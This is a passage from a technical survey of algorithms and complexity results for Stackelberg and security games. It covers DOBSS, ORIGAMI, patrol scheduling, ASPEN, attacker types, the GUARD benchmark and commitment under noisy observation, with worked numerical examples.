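This last line ensures that each type plays a best response. Its left half makes a(l) at least as high as type l's payoff from every action. If type l plays j, then q(l, j) is 1 and the right half is zero, so a(l) must equal the payoff from j, and j must be a best response. If he doesn't play j, the right half is too large to rule anything out.

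The objective still multiplies two unknowns, xᵢ and q(l, j), which a linear program does not allow. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new unknown z(l, i, j) and add constraints that make z equal xᵢ in the column type l plays and 0 in the others. They also require every type's z to give the same x, since the leader cannot tailor her strategy to a type she hasn't identified.

DOBSS doesn't need to list combinations of replies because the follower types never interact. A combination is optimal exactly when each type's reply is optimal for that type, so the program can check the types separately. With 10 leader actions and six types with 10 actions each, it has 600 continuous unknowns and 60 yes-or-no unknowns, while the older approach uses a matrix with a million columns.

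Those 60 unknowns still encode a million combinations, and in the worst case a solver has to check all of them. It usually avoids this by letting the undecided q(l, j) take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on what the leader could earn from a whole group of combinations. The solver drops the group if that limit is below the leader's payoff in a solution it has already found.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on a security robot that patrols two houses per route and faces up to 14 types of robber. With two houses in total and 14 types, solving one program per combination took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1. But this comparison overstates the advantage of DOBSS, because a robot with two houses has only two routes. Its strategies form a line segment, and each type of robber changes his choice of house at most once along it. The optimum is therefore one of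 at most 16 strategies, the two endpoints and up to 14 switching points, which are few enough to check by hand.

The four-house games, with 12 routes, are a fairer test. The older method could solve them with at most five types within the half-hour limit, while DOBSS solved them with all 14 types within 400 seconds. DOBSS was also 62% faster on average than ASAP, a heuristic that restricts how finely the leader can randomise and that wrongly reported many larger games to have no solution. But DOBSS's running time still grew exponentially. With seven houses, nearly all games with more than eight types exceeded the limit on the desktop computer of the time.

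### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, the leader commits to what she will do in every situation that may arise. An algorithm can find her best commitment in polynomial time if the game is a tree with no chance events, and the players take turns and see every earlier move. It works backward from the end of the game, recording for each position which pairs of payoffs she can bring about for herself and the follower.

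*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of why those sets of pairs can be awkward. The follower can leave at once and get 2, or stay and choose between two branches, in each of which the leader moves last. Through her commitments, she can steer him to an outcome that gives her 2 and him 1, or to one that gives her 1 and him 3. He would leave rather than accept 1, so she has to settle for the second outcome. An even mixture of the two would give her 1.5 and him 2, which is enough to keep him. But the follower chooses the branch, and he won't randomise between branches that give him 1 and 3.

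Suppose chance picks one of many such subgames, with different stakes, after the follower has decided whether to stay. In each subgame the leader can take the outcome she prefers or give him the one he prefers, but his average payoff must be at least what he would get by leaving. Choosing the subgames in which she takes her preferred outcome is the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer used it to show that chance makes these games NP-hard to solve.

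Knapsack is NP-hard but has good approximation algorithms, and Bošanský and colleagues adapt them to these games. For each position, their algorithm keeps a table of the most the leader can offer the follower while securing a given payoff for herself. It rounds her payoffs to keep the table short but never rounds his, since a small error there could change his choice. The result is within any chosen ε of the optimum, and the running time grows with the cube of 1/ε. If the players sometimes move simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard even without chance, and they left open whether a good approximation exists.

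Signals remove the difficulty in all of these trees. In the example, the leader can toss a coin, tell the follower which branch to take, and commit to making the other branch unattractive. He then expects 2 from staying, and she earns 1.5. With signals, she can reach any mixture of her available outcomes, so the set of payoff pairs is convex and an algorithm only has to track its corners.

The problem is also NP-hard when different paths lead to the same position and the leader must act the same way there whatever the path, since each such position adds a choice that affects many paths at once. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) lets the leader's strategy depend on a small public memory of what has happened. Through this memory, the follower receives recommended moves. If he departs from them, the memory switches permanently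 to a "red flag" state and the leader punishes him. A polynomial-time algorithm then finds the optimum, even in games with loops, though chance moves make the problem NP-hard again.

Similarly, *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that finding the best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard in games whose state changes at random from round to round.

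### Too many strategies to list

All of this assumes that we can list the players' strategies. A driver crossing a grid of 20 by 20 blocks has more than 137 billion shortest routes, so a method that goes through them one at a time is impractical, even if its running time is polynomial in the number of routes. This is often not an obstacle in zero-sum games, because if the strategy sets have a suitable structure, a fast way to compute best responses is enough to find the equilibrium.

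Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, show that being able to compute best responses quickly is not enough when the players' interests partly overlap. In their main example, each player chooses a matching in a network, meaning a set of links that share no endpoints. The follower wants his matching to overlap with the leader's. The leader wants hers to overlap with a relabelled copy of his, in which each link stands for some other link. Best responses are fast to compute in this game. But if the leader plays a fixed matching, the follower copies it, so she needs a matching that resembles its own relabelling, which is hard to find. Blum and colleagues prove that the game is APX-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP.

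They also describe large games that remain easy to solve, provided the leader can offer rebates. In one example, an authority spreads a total toll of 1 over a road network. A driver has three routes that cost 3, 3.2 and 3.4 before tolls. The authority puts 0.6 on a road shared by the first two routes and 0.4 on a road shared by the first and third. The tolls bring the costs to 4, 3.8 and 3.8, so he takes the second route and pays 0.6, the most that tolls alone can raise. If the authority adds a rebate of 0.2 for the first route, that route also costs 3.8, so he takes it and the authority collects 0.8 after the rebate.

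*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives another example where easy best responses don't make the leader's problem easy. It studies players who care about risk as well as expected payoff. The follower's exact best response can be computed in polynomial time, but finding a commitment within a small constant of the optimum is NP-hard.

If the follower's problem is hard, the leader's can be harder than NP. In a pricing game, the leader sets the prices of some products, competitors' prices are fixed, and the follower buys the cheapest combination that meets his needs. *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025) proves that for more than 50 NP-complete follower problems, including the travelling salesman problem, the game is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. A problem in this class is to decide whether some choice exists that works against every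 possible reply. Experts believe that the class is strictly larger than NP. If it is, no compact mixed-integer program like DOBSS can express these games.

### Several followers

With two or more followers, the leader's commitment leaves the followers with a game to play among themselves. The usual assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium of that game, and the one best for the leader if there are several. Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017) show in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee the leader even a fraction of the optimum that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. The problem is hard even if the leader has only one action, because finding the followers' Nash equilibrium that is best for her is NP-hard.

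The problem is easier when the followers use only pure strategies. For each pair of follower actions, a linear program can find the leader's best commitment that leaves neither follower wanting to switch. This works only if the followers settle on the equilibrium the leader prefers. If they settle on the one she likes least, her commitment must rule out every bad equilibrium, so for each bad pair of actions at least one follower must want to switch. A linear program cannot express this either-or condition, and *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) proves that this version is as hard to approximate as the one with mixed strategies.

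The 2006 result for three players concerns a different arrangement, in which the leader commits, the second player then commits, and the third responds. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. The first two players have the same payoffs and choose nodes. The third can exploit them if the leader's nodes leave some link untouched, or if the two together play some node too rarely. They avoid this only if the leader mixes evenly over a cover containing half the nodes and the second player mixes evenly over the other half, so finding the optimal commitment means finding such a cover. In a chain of four nodes, for example, the leader plays the two in the middle and the second player plays the two ends.

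### What payments and signals change

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* analyzes most of these cases for a leader who can also promise payments. With payments, the two-player game is still easy to solve, and the three-player games with mixed commitments are still hard.

Signals matter much more with several followers than with one, where they gained the leader nothing. If the leader can privately recommend an action to each follower, her signals coordinate the followers, which removes the need to search for a Nash equilibrium. The merged program from the previous section then extends to any number of players, with or without payments, and is still a single linear program that finds the optimum.

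Neither device helps with follower types, and payments can make the problem harder. A leader who must commit to a pure strategy and cannot pay can easily find her best action even with many types, by checking how every type responds to each one. If she can pay, she faces the same problem as a shop that sells several items to customers who each want only one. The payment she offers for each action works like a price, and she must set these prices without knowing the follower's type. Setting them optimally is hard under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, even if the payments are her only decision.

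### When the leader cannot randomise

Mixing often makes the leader's problem easier to solve, because probabilities vary continuously and linear programs can handle them, and it often raises her payoff too. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that when the leader has several types and each must commit to a single action, the problem is also NP-hard, by reduction from vertex cover. Each type picks a node, and the follower punishes the leader for any edge that none of the chosen nodes touches. If each type may mix, linear programming solves the two-player game.

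*Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) examines the same contrast in a market. Two firms, each with n robotaxis, compete for the same n riders. The leader assigns one vehicle to each rider, the follower sees this and assigns his own, and each rider takes the closer vehicle, or the leader's in a tie. The game is zero-sum, and the leader's payoff is the number of riders who take her vehicles.

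The follower's reply is a matching between his vehicles and the riders he can reach first. By Kőnig's theorem, the largest such matching is the same size as the smallest set of riders and vehicles that includes at least one member of every pair he could match. The leader can therefore replace the follower's maximisation with a minimisation and include it in her own program. If she may randomise, one linear program solves the game despite the enormous number of assignments.

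A firm can hardly randomize its fleet assignment, however, since it wants to position vehicles in advance and keep pickup times predictable. With a fixed assignment, deciding whether the leader can keep even one rider is NP-complete, and coming within (1/24 − δ)n riders of the optimum is NP-hard for any constant δ > 0.

Caragiannis and colleagues' algorithm solves the program for the randomised game, splits the answer into fixed assignments and keeps the best one, which is never more than n/2 riders short of the optimum. The worst-case error therefore grows in proportion to n, but the upper and lower bounds on it differ by a factor of 12. The guarantee is useful only when the leader is in a strong position. With 100 riders, the algorithm guarantees at least 55 when the optimum is 90, but less than one when the optimum is 50. On real ride-hailing data it did much better than its guarantee.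 If all riders and vehicles lie along a line, an exact method takes time proportional to n³.

### Difficulty by class of game

| Game | Finding the optimal commitment | A change that alters the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one follower type | Polynomial | Adding follower types: NP-hard |
| Several follower types | NP-hard, and hard to approximate | Reported types and lotteries over strategies: polynomial |
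| Three players who commit in turn | NP-hard | Pure strategies only: polynomial |
| Several followers in a Nash equilibrium | NP-hard, and hard to approximate | Private signals: polynomial |
| Turn-taking on a tree, no chance | Polynomial | Several paths to one position: NP-hard without memory |
| Turn-taking on a tree, with chance | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | Signals: polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves on a tree | NP-hard | Signals: polynomial |
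| Exponentially many strategies | Polynomial or APX-hard, depending on the payoffs | Zero-sum payoffs: often polynomial |
| Pricing with an NP-complete follower problem | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Not known |
| Robotaxi assignment, fixed | NP-hard, even within about n/24 riders | Randomising, or a market along a line: polynomial |

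## How do security games assign a limited number of guards?

Security games are Stackelberg games in which the leader, a defender, spreads a limited number of guards over a set of targets. The follower, an attacker, learns by watching how likely each target is to be guarded, then picks one to strike. The defender usually has too many strategies to list, since there are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) showed how to solve such games without listing the placements, and its model became the standard one.

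### Four payoffs for each target

In this model, the players' payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. Each target therefore has four payoffs, one for each player with a guard there and one for each without. In one example, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the target is guarded, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if it isn't. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum. The attacker may most want to hit a famous building, even if the defender would lose more from an attack on a fuel depot.

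The coverage of a target is the probability that a guard protects it. If the coverage is c, each player's expected payoff is c times their guarded payoff plus (1 − c) times their unguarded payoff. At a coverage of 0.5, the expected payoffs in the example are 10 for the attacker and −7.5 for the defender.

The way the guards are randomised affects both players' expected payoffs only through each target's coverage, the probability that it is guarded. With 10 guards and 100 targets, the defender can therefore choose 100 coverages instead of 17 trillion probabilities, one for each way of placing the guards. As in the method for two-player games, she solves one linear program for each target that she might want the attacker to strike. The unknowns are the coverages, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the number of guards.

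In random games with 20 targets and five guards, DOBSS, the general solver that lists every placement of the guards, took 4.68 minutes on average, while a program that works with coverage took 0.002 seconds.

Sinha, Fang and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Security Games*, call the assumption about payoffs key, but it doesn't always hold. A guard standing between two buildings may partly protect both, and guarding a target may cost something even if nobody attacks it.

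### Raising coverage until the attacker is indifferent

Suppose one guard protects three targets. Both players get 0 if the guard is at the target that the attacker strikes, and otherwise they get:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff if unguarded** | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| **Defender's payoff if unguarded** | −5 | −8 | −1 |

If the defender gives each target a third of the guard's time, the attacker expects 6.67, 4 and 2 from the three targets, so he strikes target 1 and she loses 3.33 on average. If she always guards target 2, where she has the most to lose, he strikes target 1 and she loses 5. If she divides the guard's time in proportion to her own losses, she loses 3.21 on average, which is hardly better than dividing it equally. All three plans leave target 1 too exposed, given how much the attacker values it.

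Kiekintveld and colleagues solve the game with ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference). The method starts with no targets covered and adds coverage to the attacker's favourite until the next one is equally attractive to him. It then adds coverage to both, keeping him indifferent between them, until a third becomes as attractive, and so on. It stops when the guards run out or when some target is guarded all the time, since that target can't be covered any further.

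| Stage | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Guards used | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Target 2 becomes as attractive as target 1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 6 | −3 |
| The guard's time runs out | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1 | 3.75 | −1.875 |
| Target 3 would become as attractive | 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 1.2 | 3 | −1 |

At the second stage, 0.6 of the guard's time is left. Lowering the attacker's expected payoff by 1 takes 1/10 of a guard at target 1 and 1/6 at target 2, so the method divides the remaining time in that ratio, adding 0.225 at target 1 and 0.375 at target 2. The attacker now expects 3.75 from either target. Ties are broken in the defender's favour, so he strikes target 1, and the defender's expected loss is 5 × 0.375 = 1.875.

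The defender can't do better with any other coverage. She would lose only 1 if the attacker struck target 3, but making it his best choice would take 1.2 guards, which is more than she has. To lose less at target 1, she would have to cover it more and target 2 less, and he would then strike target 2. The same reasoning works in every game of this kind.

ORIGAMI doesn't use the defender's payoffs, except to require that she prefer an attack on a guarded target to one on an unguarded target. If she lost 80 instead of 8 from an attack on target 2, the best coverage would still be 0.625 and 0.375. Her losses matter only when the attacker chooses between targets that are equally attractive to him.

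A second guard would bring target 3 into the set of equally attractive targets. The coverages would rise to about 0.83, 0.72 and 0.44. The attacker would expect 1.67 from any of the three and would break the tie in the defender's favour by striking target 3. The defender's expected loss would fall from 1.875 to 0.56.

### Turning coverage into a schedule

A defender cannot send 0.83 of a guard to a target, so she randomizes over actual placements to cover each target with the probability she wants. With one guard, she simply sends him to each target with that probability. With several, she must also make sure that no two guards go to the same target.

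Suppose a defender has two guards and wants to cover three targets with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. She can lay these probabilities end to end on a line of length 2, so that target 1 runs from 0 to 0.9, target 2 from 0.9 to 1.6 and target 3 from 1.6 to 2. She then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sends the guards to the targets at the points u and u + 1.

| Random number u | Guards go to | Probability |
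|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | targets 1 and 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | targets 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | targets 2 and 3 | 0.1 |

Target 1 gets a guard with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the other two targets also get their intended coverage. No target's segment is longer than 1, so two points a distance of 1 apart never fall in the same segment. The method works for any number of guards and targets, as long as no coverage is above 1 and the coverages add up to the number of guards.

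Guards may also differ in what they can protect. Suppose the second guard in the example is a dog team that cannot work at target 1. The schedule still works if the dogs take the higher-numbered target in each pair. In general, the defender needs a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target, showing how often each guard should be at each target. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that such a table is an average of actual placements if no row or column adds up to more than 1. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use this theorem to show that the defender can find the best coverage and a schedule for it in polynomial time.

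### When one patrol covers several targets

An air marshal who flies out on one flight and back on another protects two targets, and a police patrol may pass a dozen. When one guard protects several targets, adding up how often each patrol runs can give levels of coverage that no schedule can achieve.

*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, gives an example with five flights and three marshals. A marshal can take flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 1, and no flight may carry two marshals. The coverage method assigns each of these tours a probability of one half. This uses only 2.5 marshals on average, and since each flight belongs to two tours, the method calculates a coverage of 1 for every flight. But any two tours that don't share a flight use four of the five flights, so a third tour is impossible. At least one flight is always unguarded,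 and the best coverage all five can have at once is 0.8. The defender gets 1 for a guarded attack and −5 for an unguarded one, so her true payoff is −0.2, compared with the 1 calculated by the coverage method.

The coverage method can also fail without the rule against doubling up. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard can protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the other can protect 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Their pairs always overlap in one target, so they protect only three of the four, but the method again calculates full protection for all four.

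Whether there is a fast way to find the best strategy depends on how many targets a patrol covers and whether the guards are interchangeable:

| | One target per patrol | Two targets | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical guards** | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| **Guards with different abilities** | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases remain hard even in zero-sum games. If ten guards each patrol three of 30 targets, the defender can protect every target only if there are ten permitted patrols that don't overlap. Deciding whether such a set of triples exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Patrols of two targets are easier because choosing the best set of pairs is a matching problem, which has a fast algorithm.

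### Adding schedules one at a time

Jain and colleagues handle long tours with column generation, a standard technique for linear programs with too many unknowns to write down. Each unknown here is the probability of one full plan, meaning a tour for every marshal. Their program, ASPEN, starts with a handful of plans and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the best mixture of the plans it has so far.
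2. From the solution it works out a price for each flight, which measures how much the defender would gain from a little more coverage there.
3. It searches for the plan that is worth the most at these prices. If adding that plan would improve the mixture, it goes back to the first step, and otherwise it stops.

In the five-flight example, suppose the program starts with the plan that leaves out flight 5. The attacker strikes flight 5 and the defender gets −5. Only flight 5 has a positive dual price, so the program adds a plan that covers it and leaves out, say, flight 1. Mixing the two plans evenly leaves flights 1 and 5 each uncovered half the time, and the defender gets −2. A third plan has to cover both flights and leave out another. The defender's payoff rises to −1 with three plans, −0.5 with four and −0.2 with five. Every flight then has the same dual price and every plan leaves one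 flight out, so no plan can improve the mixture.

The method saves time because most plans in a large game never enter the mixture. With 200 flights, 1,000 possible tours and ten marshals, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of tours, but ASPEN generated between 510 and 941 plans on average, depending on whether a tour had three, four or five flights.

The program also has to work out which flight the attacker will strike. A version of ORIGAMI that ignores most of the restrictions on tours gives an upper limit on the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes a given flight. ASPEN tries the flight with the highest limit first and stops once it has found a strategy at least as good as the limits for all the remaining flights.

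The problem is still NP-hard. The hard part is now finding the best new plan, which means picking valuable tours that don't overlap. This search was manageable in the tests, but there is no proof that it always will be.

### Can the defender influence how the attacker breaks a tie?

ORIGAMI makes the attacker indifferent between targets, so the defender's payoff depends heavily on which one he strikes. In the three-target game she loses 1.875 if he strikes target 1 and 5 if he strikes target 2. She can break the tie in her favor by moving a little coverage from target 1 to target 2. With coverages of 0.62 and 0.38, he expects 3.8 from target 1 and 3.72 from target 2, so he strictly prefers target 1 and she loses 1.9. If she moved coverage the other way, he would strike target 2.

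This works because the defender can change the coverage of one target without changing that of its neighbours. She can't always do this when her guards must follow fixed schedules. In another example from Guo and colleagues, a single guard either patrols targets 1, 2 and 3 together or stays at target 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker, unguarded** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
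| **Attacker, guarded** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| **Defender, unguarded** | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| **Defender, guarded** | 1 | 100 | 2 | 30 |

Let q be the probability of the patrol. The attacker's expected payoff is 1 − 2q from target 1, 2(1 − 2q) from target 2 and 3(1 − 2q) from target 3. The defender would prefer that he strike target 2, where catching him is worth 100.

| Probability of the patrol | His best target | Defender's payoff |
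|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 tie | 50 if he picks target 2 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 8.55 |

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is at q = 0.5 and gives the defender 50 if the attacker chooses target 2. But he prefers target 3 if q is any lower and target 1 if it is any higher, so she can't make target 2 his first choice by adjusting q slightly. She can count on roughly 0 at or near q = 0.5. Setting q just above 9/14 instead leads him to attack target 4 and gives her almost 8.79.

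Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some defender strategy makes attacking it the attacker's only best response. A linear program can check this for each target by maximising the margin by which the attacker prefers it. The defender then solves the game as usual, considering only inducible targets. If two targets are always equally attractive to the attacker, the method treats them as one and assumes that he strikes the one that is worse for the defender. The result is the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium from the first section, which took about as long to compute as the strong one.

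The two equilibria agree if a guard may skip any stop on a patrol and the target that the attacker is supposed to strike has some coverage. If the patrol in the example skipped target 2 on one round in a hundred, coverage there would fall to 0.495 while targets 1 and 3 stayed at 0.5. The attacker would then strictly prefer target 2, and the defender would get 49.5. Skipping isn't always possible, though, since an air marshal on connecting flights can't sit out the middle one.

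To see how often the problem arises, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the settings, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the equilibrium strategy could guarantee in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14% of games, another strategy guaranteed the defender more than the equilibrium strategy did.

These percentages probably overstate the risk for games with finely measured payoffs. The four-target example depends on three of the attacker's payoffs reaching zero at exactly the same q. If he got −1.9 instead of −2 for being caught at target 2, it would be his best target whenever q was between about 0.48 and 0.53, and the defender could induce him to strike it. At −2.1 he would never strike it, and the equilibrium would not predict that he does. The random games used whole-number payoffs between −5 and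 5, which makes such coincidences common. They would also arise if an agency scored its targets on a short scale.

### Several types of attacker

Finding the optimal commitment in a security game is NP-hard if the attacker may be one of several types, even when each guard protects one target and each type strikes once. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) proves this by turning logic puzzles into security games.

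A satisfiability puzzle asks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes every clause in a list, such as "x or not y", hold. The game has one target for each variable, one for its negation, and as many guards as variables. A permanent guard on a target marks that statement as false. The game also has a bonus target, where an attack is worth 1 to the defender, and a disaster target, where an attack is ruinous. Some attacker types strike the disaster target if a variable and its negation both have any coverage, and others do so if every statement in a particular clause has any coverage. The remaining types attack the bonus target only if a particular statement is guarded all the time. To collect the largest possible bonus without a disaster, the defender has to post each guard permanently, and the guards' positions then give a solution to the puzzle.

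The seemingly fast algorithm for Nash equilibrium from the previous section is by Li and colleagues. It resembles ORIGAMI but handles many attackers. It starts with no guards, so each type of attacker goes to his favourite target, and gradually adds coverage. As it does, it moves attackers between targets they like equally well, so that everyone keeps playing a best response. The only upper bound Li and colleagues could prove on the number of rounds is exponential.

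Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists was still an open question in October 2026. Conitzer first wrote it up for a 2015 research programme. In *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr studied a related case, in which a single type of attacker strikes several targets at once. In that case, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium, but finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard.

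If a game has several Nash equilibria, it doesn't matter which one the defender plays as long as they are interchangeable, meaning that any defender strategy from one equilibrium and any attacker strategy from another also form an equilibrium. Li and colleagues state as a theorem that the equilibria are interchangeable in all their games. Conitzer now says only that this appears to hold in generic games, which have no special coincidences among the payoffs, and credits the result to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

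### Test games built from real maps

Researchers need games on which to compare their solvers, but security agencies don't publish what their targets are worth. Many tests, including those of ASPEN, have therefore used random payoffs. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUARD* that random payoffs make poor tests because they tend to make the defender's job too easy.

Suppose the attacker's gain and the defender's loss at each of 100 targets are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker's ten favourite targets are all worth about 0.9 or more to him. At one of those ten, the defender would probably lose only about 0.09. She can steer him to it by guarding each of the other nine with a small probability, which takes about half a guard at most in total. In general, Krever and colleagues prove that one guard is enough to keep her expected loss below a constant divided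 by the square root of the number of targets.

GUARD builds games from public data. In its poaching games, rangers protect elephants whose positions come from GPS collars, including collars on six animals in Cameroon's Lobéké National Park. In its city games, police protect sites such as hospitals and power stations in New York. A site's value depends on its type and how many people live nearby. Patrols start and finish at real ranger bases or police stations, so the map determines which targets a patrol can cover together.

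The comparison below uses a poaching game and a game set in Manhattan's Chinatown. Patrols can cover several targets in both, and neither is zero-sum.

| Game | Defender's payoff | Strategies in her mixture | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poaching, data-based** | −0.207 | 9 | 0.46 s |
| Poaching, random target values | −0.253 | 1.7 | 0.35 s |
| Poaching, random values and patrols | −0.270 | 1.4 | 0.45 s |
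| **City, data-based** | −0.408 | 14 | 838 s |
| City, random target values | −0.013 | 1 | 116 s |
| City, random values and patrols | −0.032 | 1 | 1.57 s |

In the city game, as the theory predicts, random values let the defender use a single fixed plan with almost no loss, and the solver finished much sooner. In the poaching game, random values also reduced the mixture to one or two plans, but they left the defender slightly worse off. In zero-sum poaching games, random values had the opposite effect on mixing, and the data-based versions needed only about 40% to 70% as many strategies as the random ones. Random payoffs can therefore understate or overstate how much mixing a defender needs, and solving times measured on them may be a poor guide to real patrol problems.

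The GUARD games are approximations. A formula sets the value of each site, and nobody outside the agencies knows how closely these values match the agencies' own estimates. Some of the games are trivial because no patrol can reach a valuable target in the time allowed, so the attacker strikes it.

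## What if the attacker cannot see the strategy, makes mistakes or has unknown goals?

The calculations in the previous section assume that the attacker knows the coverage of every target, always attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for him, and values the targets as the defender thinks he does. The best coverage often stays the same if the attacker cannot observe the guards, but it can change a great deal if he makes mistakes or the defender has misjudged his goals.

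### Commitment seen through noise

Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) showed that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In the matrix game, suppose the leader commits to Bottom and the follower sees her action correctly 99% of the time. If he is sure that she plays Bottom, he treats any sighting of Top as an error and still plays Right. But then she can play Top and earn 4 instead of 3, so she cannot be certain to play Bottom in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is Top and Left, which gives her 2, the same as if he saw nothing.

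The argument covers only pure equilibria. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the matrix game, the leader plays Bottom 99% of the time. The follower plays Right whenever he sees Bottom. When he sees Top, it is equally likely that she played Top and he saw it correctly (0.01 × 0.99) or that she played Bottom and he misread it (0.99 × 0.01). In that case he is indifferent and plays Right 49% of the time, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for her. She earns 2.99, almost the 3 she would earn under perfect observation.

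Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium for Bagwell's own payoffs. At 99% accuracy there are three: the pure one, one in which the leader rarely takes the Stackelberg action, and one in which she nearly always does. This last equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and the same threshold applies in the matrix game. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, small noise always leaves an equilibrium close to at least one of the noise-free outcomes.

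Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a selection rule that picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) studies processes in which players learn or imitate over time. Only one of them always leads to the Stackelberg outcome, and in typical cases the players reach the same outcome as they would without commitment.

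Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on 142 students. The leader's payoffs, in German marks, were 1.60 times those in the matrix game, and the follower's incentives were unchanged. The signal was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round |
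|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers mostly trusted the signal. When it indicated the Stackelberg action, they replied as if the leader had not committed in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned this and committed more often. The groups were small. Leaders with perfect signals also did worse than those with slightly noisy ones, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the pure equilibrium.

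Observing the leader can be noisy, and it also takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he couldn't observe it at all. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, and a leader whom nobody watches plays her dominant action. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players are only approximately rational.

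### When the same coverage works either way

In many security games, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching doesn't have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, because any Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this holds if every subset of a permitted schedule is also a permitted schedule. Los Angeles International Airport meets this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers a single place.

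The proof uses a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's. Suppose a coverage is the defender's best reply to some mixture of attacks in the original game. It is then also her best reply in the zero-sum game to a rescaled mixture that puts more weight on targets where her stake is large relative to his. Her Nash strategies are therefore the same in both games. In the zero-sum game, they are the strategies that minimize the attacker's best payoff.

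An optimal commitment also holds the attacker to this minimum. Suppose it left him with more. The defender could start from a coverage that holds him to the minimum, then reduce it at the targets he favoured under her original commitment until each is worth slightly more than the minimum to him. He would still favour those targets, but they would be better protected than before, so the original commitment was not optimal. She can reduce coverage this way only if guards can skip some stops on a patrol and keep the others.

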